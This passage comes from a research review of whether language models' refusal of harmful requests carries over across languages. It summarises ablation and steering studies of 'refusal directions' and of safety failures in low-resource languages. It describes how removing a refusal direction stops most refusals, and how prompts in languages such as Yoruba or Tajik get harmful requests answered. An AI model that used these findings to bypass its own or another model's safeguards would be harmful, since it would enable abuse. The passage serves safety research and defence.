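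Research on shared internal states suggests the opposite. In the toy model, the French version of the first harmful prompt has the state (−5, 2, 3). Its projection onto the harmfulness direction is 3, the same as in English. If the model refuses whenever this projection is high enough, it will refuse the French request even if its safety training included no French examples. Wei and colleagues mention earlier claims that safety training generalises across languages, but they took the Base64 results as a reason for caution about more unusual inputs.

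The prediction fails if the model stores topic and harm for French prompts in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees from the English ones. The harmful French prompt would then lie at (−5, −3, 2) and the harmless one on the same topic at (−5, 1, 2). Both would have a projection of 2 onto the English direction, because that projection would reflect a French prompt's topic instead of its harm.

Some evidence suggests that safety training builds on concepts the model already has, which would help refusal spread to other forms of the same request. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a refusal direction taken from the chat model also worked in the version that had only been pretrained. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* studied borderline requests that a small Gemma model normally answered.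 Strengthening an internal feature for "infectious disease" while the model processed a request about laboratory work made it refuse, and the refusal was about infectious disease. If the same feature responds to Swahili text about infectious disease, it could help produce refusals in Swahili too.

The two predictions differ most clearly for requests that a model understands but whose form its safety training did not cover. Mismatched generalisation predicts that the model will refuse fewer of these than of the same requests in plain English. If refusal depends on shared meaning, the model should refuse about as many. Many results could fall between the two. Suppose a model refuses when the projection onto its refusal direction is above 2, and a harmful request scores 3 in English but 1.5 in Swahili. The model then uses the same direction for both languages but refuses only the English request.

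Under Zhao's distinction, a request in an unfamiliar form could also project strongly onto the harmfulness direction at its last token but not onto the refusal direction before the reply. Recognition of harm would then carry over to the new form, but the step from recognition to refusal would not. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these cases. Doing so requires measuring both projections for the same requests in several languages or encodings, and checking separately that the model understood them.

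## Does refusal learned in English carry over to other languages?

If a model uses the same direction to refuse harmful requests in every language, removing the direction found with English prompts should also stop refusals in French or Thai. If each language has its own mechanism, the French and Thai refusals should continue. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 14 languages. Removing the English direction stopped most refusals in nearly all of them, but later experiments in less common languages have found limits to this result.

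Wang and colleagues tested finished models, whose safety training may have included German or Thai examples. Their results can therefore show that refusals in two languages depend on the same direction, but not that a model trained to refuse only in English would also refuse in German.

### The same requests in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 other languages. The harmful prompts came from three safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. Every language has the same 572 harmful test prompts, so differences in topic can't explain differences in refusal, although poor translation could. When they translated the prompts back into English and compared their meaning with that of the originals, the similarity score was 91 out of 100 for Dutch, 82 for Thai and 72 for Yoruba.

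The table shows the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answered instead of refusing. The WildGuard classifier judged the replies, which were first machine-translated into English where necessary.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
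| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

In the other seven languages, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 16.3%. Yoruba stands out in all three models. But scarce training text can't be the only cause of weak refusal, since Llama also answered a quarter of the requests in Japanese, a high-resource language.

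Any reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even a garbled one, so these rates don't measure how many replies were harmful. In one Korean example from a later experiment, Gemma agreed to write a demeaning campaign but then produced a supportive one.

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model refuses reliably in it. They highlight compliance rates above 10% but don't use 10% as a strict cut-off. Qwen exceeds it in German, Chinese and Thai, and they still treat all three as safety-aligned.

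### Removing and adding the English direction

To find a language's refusal direction, Wang and colleagues followed a method that Arditi and colleagues had developed for English:

1. They computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference from 128 prompts of each kind, at each layer and at each of the fixed markers after the request. Each difference was a candidate direction.
2. They removed each candidate in turn and measured how much less likely the model became to begin with a refusal.
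3. They discarded candidates whose removal changed the model's first word too much in general, and kept the one that reduced refusal most.

For the second step, they used a refusal score:

score = log(P) − log(1 − P),

where P is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal in that language, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. The score is about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about −2.2 when P is 0.1. Before computing any directions, they dropped harmful prompts with a negative score, because the model would probably answer those. This filter works well in German but could leave little to work with in a language where the model rarely refuses.

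Removing the English direction at every layer and token position while the models responded to the test prompts sharply increased compliance in all the safety-aligned languages, in models from four families. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%, so most of the refusals it still produced in that language also depended on the English direction.

An intervention can also stop refusals by damaging the model. In Llama 3.1, removing the English direction cut English refusals from 99% to 2% but lowered accuracy on a general exam only from 68.5% to 68.0%. As a control, the researchers removed two of the candidate directions they had discarded. Removing one left refusals at 100%, but removing the other, from layer 3, cut them to 55%. Removing a poorly chosen direction can suppress many refusals, which matters for some of the results in low-resource languages.

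The reverse test gave similar results. Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and roughly halved it in Yoruba, to 28%. The direction can therefore cause refusals in Yoruba, but this doesn't show that Gemma distinguishes harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, because adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests.

### Directions found in other languages

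To check whether English directions work better than others, Wang and colleagues repeated the removal test with directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Removing any one of these directions stopped most refusals in the other safety-aligned languages, with compliance close to or above 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Those from Yoruba mostly did not, although they worked better in Gemma, which refuses more Yoruba requests than the other two models do.

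The languages' refusal directions were also nearly parallel. The cosine between one language's refusal direction and another's harmful-minus-harmless difference was highest near the layers the researchers took the directions from, which were around layer 12 in Llama, layers 15–19 in Qwen and 19–23 in Gemma.

These cosines alone would be weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, and the removal tests are stronger. Translation preserves the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between them could be similar in two languages even if the model refused in only one.

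Research on individual neurons also supports a shared mechanism. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found a small set of safety neurons shared by several languages, and suppressing them made models less safe in many lower-resource languages at once. *Safety Kernel* (2026) also found a small set of shared neurons, and manipulating them changed safety behaviour across languages.

### Does weaker separation explain the failures?

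A shared direction makes it harder to explain why the models answer so many harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. When they plotted the models' internal states in two dimensions, harmful and harmless English prompts formed distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between them.

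To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own group, and b its average distance to the states in the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average of s over all states. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
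| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba comes second in Llama and Qwen. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answers 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma, where compliance rises as separation falls across the five languages, as expected.

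Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba states are packed closely together, which raises the silhouette score even when the gap to the harmless ones is small. That may be true, but then the score is a poor measure of the separation their explanation depends on.

Like AUROC, the silhouette score stays the same when the harmful and harmless groups shift by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses when a state's projection onto the refusal direction is above 2. In English, two harmful prompts have projections of 3 and 5, and two harmless ones have −1 and 1. The silhouette score is 0.47, and the model refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones. In another language, every projection is 3 lower, so the harmful prompts are at 0 and 2 and the harmless ones at −4 and −2. The score is still 0.47, but no projection is above 2, so the model answers all four prompts.

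Another of their experiments fits this second explanation better. In six languages other than English and Yoruba, they took the average state for harmful prompts the model answered and subtracted the average for those it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the states of the answered prompts, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less. A prompt's position along the line through the two averages therefore affects whether the model refuses it, and the model would answer more harmful prompts in a language whose prompts all lie further towards the "answer" end. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports such a shift in six low-resource languages, including Yoruba.

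### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, and the results for it might not be typical. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian (close to Russian), Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic). Before any intervention, the only model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

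With starting points this high, compliance after removal is misleading by itself. A direction with no effect at all would leave compliance in Tajik at 92%, which looks like successful transfer. Ivanova therefore reports a normalised effect, which compares the rise in compliance with the largest rise possible:

normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.998, so almost no refusals remained. The normalised effect, which is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, was 0.751 / 0.753, or about 1.00. The model already complied with most Bashkir requests, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance only from 0.879 to 0.895, a normalised effect of 0.016 / 0.121, or about 0.13.

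The table gives the normalised effect for every pair of languages. Each row shows the language the direction came from, and each column shows the language of the test prompts.

| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

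The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked well except in Bashkir and, to a lesser extent, Tajik. Ivanova concludes from the last two rows that directions from languages in which the model hardly ever refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language.

The Tajik row doesn't fully support this. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (95% confidence interval 68.2% to 75.5%). This large effect may not be specific to refusal, because removing a discarded candidate direction in the control test on Llama also cut refusals by almost half. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-14B would show how much of the Tajik effect is specific to refusal.

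The normalised effect is also unstable when compliance is already high before removal. In Tajik, where the model refused only 8% of harmful prompts, a change of one percentage point in compliance moves the normalised effect by 0.125. In Bashkir, removing the Belarusian direction gives a compliance rate with a confidence interval of 0.869 to 0.921. Even if the starting rate of 0.879 were exact, the normalised effect could be between −0.08 and 0.35, so removing the direction may have had no effect.

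Removing the supposed refusal direction for Bashkir clearly lowered compliance in Bashkir, from 87.9% to 72.2%. The model refused more often without it, which suggests that the calculated direction represents something other than refusal.

In a toy example of how that can happen, the second coordinate stands for wording typical of harmful prompts and the third for refusal. In English, where the model refuses harmful prompts, the harmful-minus-harmless difference is (0, 1, 4). In Bashkir, where it answers nearly all of them, the difference is (0, 1, 0.2), which mostly reflects wording. Removing the Bashkir direction from a refused English prompt at (5, 1, 4) gives about (5, −0.7, 3.7), so the refusal coordinate hardly changes.

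The filter on refusal scores should reduce this problem by keeping only harmful prompts that the model is likely to refuse. But few harmful Bashkir prompts would pass the filter, and typical refusal openings are hard to identify in a language with so few refusals. Poor transfer from Bashkir therefore doesn't show that the model refuses Bashkir requests through a separate mechanism. The English direction had an effect of 0.81 in Bashkir, which suggests that most of the few Bashkir refusals depend on the shared mechanism.

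Adding the English refusal direction gives further evidence, because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was high enough to fall substantially. It dropped from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, compared with 25% to 1% in Belarusian. The direction can therefore produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but less reliably than in Belarusian.

Ivanova also looked for similar directions at other layers. At layer 30, which supplied the directions for the removal tests, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The two were most similar around layers 35–40, while Tajik was most similar to English around layers 20–25. So the model may represent something related to refusal in these languages, but at different layers.

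That would explain why a Bashkir direction from layer 30 is ineffective. However, when researchers compare many layers and token positions, the highest cosine will be above average partly by chance. That cosine could also reflect topic, as could the cosines in PolyRefuse. A stronger test would be to take the Bashkir direction from layers 35–40 and check whether removing it stops refusals.

The separation explanation fits this model better than it fits Llama or the smaller Qwen. The silhouette score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which is close to the order of their compliance rates. Yoruba scored 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a language's score can differ greatly even between two models from the same family.

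The machine translations add some uncertainty because Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages studied, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Ivanova was least confident in the Bashkir translations.

### Literal translations and natural phrasing

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDNA, a dataset for testing requests that don't sound translated. It contains two versions of each harmful question, taken from an English benchmark, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers first corrected a machine translation to produce the literal version, then rewrote it to fit their community's culture and natural language use. Some changes are small. In one Swahili pair, the rewritten version differs mainly in using an English loanword for "fake".

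Oppong and colleagues computed a harmful-minus-harmless difference for English and for both versions in each African language. They then measured how much of the English difference remained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English).

If the English difference is (0, 0, 4) and the Hausa one is (0, 3, 1), the retained share is 4/16, or 25%. A negative share would mean the Hausa difference points partly in the opposite direction from the English one.

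The table shows the results at layer 16, with the literal version first and the culturally adapted version second.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

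In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English difference remained. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where 27% remained. This share is the product of the cosine with the English difference (0.46) and the length relative to it (about 0.59).

Cultural adaptation changed the retained share by at most about three percentage points. The loss was already present in the literal translations, so natural phrasing can't be the main reason for it. The cosines between the harmful-minus-harmless differences for literal and adapted translations were also high, at 0.95 to 0.996. However, both differences are computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which raises the cosine whatever the harmful prompts contain.

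The harmless prompts cause a more serious problem. Oppong and colleagues took the English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from multilingual instruction data. The differences between harmful and harmless prompts may therefore partly reflect the type of text, and the effect of text type can vary between languages.

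Suppose the second coordinate of a toy model stands for text type and the third for harm. If the English difference is (0, 3, 4) and the Hausa difference is (0, −3, 4), the harm coordinates are identical, but the opposite text-type coordinates reduce the retained share to (−9 + 16)/25, or 28%. PolyRefuse avoids this problem by translating the same harmless prompts into every language. Without matched harmless prompts, we can't tell from LoDNA's figures how much of the loss concerns harm.

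Oppong and colleagues connected the internal measurements with behaviour by calculating the probability that a model would produce one of a set of standard refusal phrases. The average was about 1%, which they interpret as an almost complete failure to refuse. But models can also refuse in other words. Aziz and colleagues used a language model to judge whole replies to PolyRefuse prompts in Swahili, and found that Llama-3.1 refused 38.6% of them and Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9%. Those rates are still far below the English rates, but well above the 0.2% measured with the phrase list for Swahili. The two studies used different prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

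### Could the choice of layer explain the loss?

The retained shares all come from layer 16, which is halfway through Llama and Mistral and slightly further through Qwen. If a model represents harm in Hausa at a later layer than in English, a measurement at layer 16 could miss it.

Some evidence suggests that safety-related signals may be clearest at different layers in different languages. Probes trained on English became more confident that harmful Hausa and Twi prompts were unsafe at some of the later layers that Oppong and colleagues tested. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find the features that best predicted harmful replies. In Llama-3.1, these features were most informative at layer 19 for English, 26 for Hindi, 27 for Arabic and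 31 for Chinese.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, layer choice is unlikely to explain much. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and found that removing it reduced refusals most at layer 15, next to layer 16, which was used for LoDNA. At layer 15, that direction also distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Amharic. Wang and colleagues found the greatest similarity between languages in Qwen at layers 15–19.

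Layer choice could matter more in Llama. Aziz and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction worked best at layer 10, and similarity between languages was highest around layer 12. Layer 16 may therefore be too late to find the direction that controls refusal, or too early to find the features that best predict a harmful reply.

The results conflict partly because the researchers used different measures. A harmfulness direction can rank most harmful prompts above harmless ones even if the average gap between them is only a tenth of the gap in English, as long as the states within each group vary little. For Qwen, the mismatched harmless prompts and the different measures seem more likely than the layer to explain the conflict.

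Choosing a better layer might also reduce the loss without eliminating it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compared the direction for the model's assistant persona across languages at every layer. The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages narrowed in later layers, but low-resource languages remained furthest from English throughout. Repeating the LoDNA calculation at every layer, with the same harmless prompts in all languages, would show whether harmfulness follows this pattern too.

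### What can "universal" mean?

The evidence best supports reading "universal" to mean that refusals in different languages depend on a shared direction. Removing the English direction stopped most refusals in every language where the models refused reliably, and most of the few refusals in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. We would not expect this if each language had a separate refusal mechanism. The detailed results come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that larger or newer models work the same way.

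Languages can share a refusal direction and still have different refusal rates, because a request also has to activate the direction strongly enough for the model to refuse. This is why the English direction can have a normalised effect of 0.89 in Tajik even though the model answers 92% of harmful requests in that language.

Researchers can't find the "universal" refusal direction equally well from every language, because they need examples of the model refusing, and these are scarce in Bashkir and Tajik. So if a direction found from Bashkir works poorly, that is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

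The shared mechanism may also depend partly on language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that, in the late layers of all three models they tested, English had the least overlap with other languages in its main safety features. They compared only the five strongest features per language, and a direction can combine many, so this finding is compatible with the removal results. But it suggests that much of what predicts a harmful reply in the layers near the output is specific to English.

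They also suppressed safety features for Vietnamese and substituted features from Chinese while the models answered Vietnamese prompts. Harmful replies became slightly less common in all three models. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but in Qwen the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, so these features affected both safety and the language of the reply in Qwen. A safety intervention that works across languages can therefore still have side effects that depend on the language.

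Whether English safety training alone would create the shared direction is a separate question. Answering it would require training one copy of a model on English-only safety data and another on multilingual safety data, then comparing their refusals and internal states in languages that neither dataset covered.

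## When refusal fails, has the model missed the harm or failed to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the model's internal states don't distinguish harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones, the model has to learn the distinction. If they do, a small adjustment to the link between detection and refusal could be enough.

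An example with made-up numbers shows how researchers try to tell the two apart. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its projection onto the refusal direction, here called its score, is above 1.5. In English, harmful prompts score 3 on average and harmless ones 0, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model then refuses 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones. In another language, two different changes would each cut refusals of harmful prompts to 50%:

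| | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Both averages fall by 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Only the harmful average falls | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 7% | 0.86 |

With bell curves of this width, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two averages:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2),

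where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When both averages fall together, the gap stays at 3 and so does the AUROC, at 0.98. Lowering the cut-off to 0 then restores the English result exactly. When only the harmful average falls, a cut-off of 0 again catches 93% of harmful prompts, but the model also refuses half of the harmless ones.

AUROC and the refusal rate on harmless prompts can show whether a model's harm signal has shifted or weakened, but the refusal rate on harmful prompts can't. Even a strong harm signal might not lead to a refusal, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal largely separately.

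### Harm that remains readable

Aziz and colleagues argue that most refusal failures in low-resource languages happen because the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. They extended PolyRefuse, the set of translated prompts from Wang and colleagues, to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each have more than 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each have less than 0.1%. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

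| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, high-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |

The average refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Human reviewers checked 600 of the low-resource replies and agreed with the judge on 92.5%. In most of the disagreements, the judge had wrongly labeled a reply as a refusal, so the true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably somewhat lower.

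To test whether the models still represented the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusals in those languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal depends on it. They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in the rest. In several cases, harmful prompts scored well above harmless ones, but the model still answered most of the harmful prompts.

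However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction back made the models refuse more, and low-resource prompts needed more of it than high-resource ones before refusals peaked. This is consistent with the signal being present but below the cut-off.

A pure downward shift doesn't fit all of the results, because it would make refusals of harmless prompts rarer, as in the example, and they rose from about 1% to 10%. Part of the rise comes from Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless prompts and Gemma 30.4%, but the low-resource average without Yoruba is still 6.5%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals there were unrelated to harm. Qwen may have declined some of these prompts because it couldn't understand them.

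An AUROC of about 0.85 is also close to the value in the example where the signal weakens. Scores in low-resource languages have probably both shifted and weakened, by amounts that vary with the language and the model. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, leaves out this possibility, but they allow for it in their conclusion.

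There is also some doubt about how much the models understood. The researchers tested them on Global-MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, to check for side effects. Before any intervention, the three models answered between 23.0% and 34.5% of questions correctly in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. The exam may understate their comprehension, since Gemma got only 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts. But a score that responds to a few alarming words could rank blunt requests correctly even in a language the model barely understands.

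### A new cut-off from a few examples

If the harm signal has mainly shifted, a few labelled examples should be enough to find the right cut-off. Aziz and colleagues tested this by keeping the high-resource direction fixed and choosing a new cut-off for each low-resource language. Choosing it from one or two harmful and harmless examples often improved the classification of new prompts, and usually worked better than using so few examples to compute a new direction in the low-resource language.

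They then built a slightly richer classifier and used it to control refusal:

1. They computed a harmfulness direction in each of the ten high-resource languages and found the ten-dimensional space that these directions span.
2. They trained a classifier on the position of each prompt's state within that space, using high-resource prompts and, in one version, 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
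3. When the classifier labelled a new prompt harmful, they added the pooled harmfulness direction to the model's state. When it labelled the prompt harmless, they removed that direction.

The table gives the average share of harmful and then harmless prompts that each model refused in the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With target-language examples |
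| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% / 13.5% | 55.1% / 16.4% | 62.7% / 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% / 10.1% | 84.3% / 8.7% | 90.8% / 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% / 5.9% | 24.3% / 5.2% | 48.0% / 6.5% |

Target-language examples mattered most for Llama, which refused fewer harmful prompts than before when the cut-off came from high-resource languages alone. Examples from one low-resource language helped almost as much in the other five for Gemma, but much less for Llama. Gemma's scores therefore seem to have moved in a similar way in all six languages.

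The gains also extended beyond machine-translated prompts. On IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages, the refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The classifier missed about 5% of these prompts. But the set has no harmless counterparts, so it can't measure how often the models would refuse legitimate questions about the same local subjects.

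These experiments show that the models' states contain enough information to sort PolyRefuse prompts fairly well, and that the refusal mechanism can still work in low-resource languages. But the models may not have been using that information, since the classifier might rely on cues such as topic or phrasing that play no part in a model's own decision.

The failures that remained after the intervention also differed between models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% as harmless, so a better classifier could catch most of them. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had labelled 68% correctly, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types.

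Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts correctly, but Qwen still failed to refuse most of these after the researchers added the direction. These failures made up 52.1% of all harmful prompts, and a poorly placed cut-off can't explain them. The judge's instructions may be part of the cause, because they don't count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a refusal. If Qwen can't write a coherent refusal in Amharic, a stronger harm signal won't make it write one.

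### Recognition comes early and refusal late

The effects of post-training may explain why a model would register harm in a language without refusing. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only what attention or the multilayer perceptron adds at each layer. These probes already worked on the pretrained models and did not get systematically better after post-training.

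To measure refusal, the study applied the logit lens before and after each addition to see whether it shifted the balance from words that typically begin an answer towards words that typically begin a refusal. An addition that shifts this balance more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones helps the model refuse selectively. After post-training, the perceptrons did this more strongly in all 18 pairs, and the median share of the effect in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

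Post-training thus seems to build on the model's existing ability to recognize harm, mainly by strengthening the later step of writing a refusal. If post-training is mostly in English, the link between recognizing harm and refusing could be weak in other languages. However, Weng and colleagues did not compare languages, and their measure depends on fixed lists of refusal and answer words.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for such a weak link in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major languages of India. In most layers of this mixture-of-experts model, each token is sent to only six of 128 small perceptrons, called experts. The researchers translated 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

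At layer 11 of 19, the harmful-minus-harmless difference pointed almost the same way in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Each harmful prompt had a matched harmless one, so a general difference in topic or style is less likely to explain the shared direction here than in PolyRefuse.

The signal was weaker outside English, however. The difference had a length of 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the other languages. Multiplying the cosine by the ratio of the lengths gives the retained share from the previous section, which was between 53% and 60%. Oppong and colleagues found a share of under 10% for most African languages in other models.

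The change that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan picked the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. They then measured the overlap between languages as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. At layer 11, the overlap between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43, equivalent to two lists with six experts in common (6/14). By layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, about the same as for experts picked at random.

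Kompella and Mahajan propose that languages share the experts that recognize harm but rely on largely language-specific experts to produce the refusal, so refusal can fail in one language without failing in others. But the overlap figures are only correlations. If harm hardly affected the choice of experts at layer 18, each list of ten "harm" experts would be mostly chance picks, and the lists would overlap just as little.

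In a steering test, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 each time the model produced a token made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). Adding a random direction of the same size led to refusals on about 13%. Only 4% of the harmless prompts went from being answered to being refused. Adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass had no effect on the output, because its influence faded within about two layers.

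Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm, but their intervention worked by strengthening the harm-detection signal. Once that signal was strong enough, the late layers produced refusals in most cases. A weak signal therefore explains these failures at least as well as a missing mechanism for refusing in Hindi or Tamil, though it may not explain the third of prompts that the model still answered.

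The samples are small. In a separate comparison of layers, steering at layer 10 produced refusals in 80% of cases instead of 65%, which suggests how noisy the results are. The researchers tested doubling the output of the last layer's experts on only six prompts. They repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B and found a similar fall in expert overlap, but did not repeat the steering test with the harmfulness direction.

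### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

An AUROC depends on the choice of harmless prompts. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from a set of everyday instructions, such as requests for recipes or summaries. A probe could separate these from requests about weapons or fraud by topic alone. Researchers call such prompts easy negatives, as opposed to hard negatives, which are harmless but closely resemble harmful prompts.

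Even in English, probes are less accurate on hard negatives. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on easy negatives and tested them on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and legitimate work on the same topic, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it for an organisation under attack. Across five models, the AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on the easy task and 0.701–0.860 on the pairs. At the original cut-offs, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. When new cut-offs were chosen on other pairs, the average error rate was still 23–33%.

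Similarly, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Probes can therefore need a new cut-off even when the language stays the same.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) applies this criticism to Aziz and colleagues. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages, using Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model trained to be multilingual. The easy condition combined harmful instructions from AdvBench, one of the sources of PolyRefuse, with everyday instructions. The hard condition used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe questions share much of their wording. The table shows the AUROC for some of the languages.

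| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
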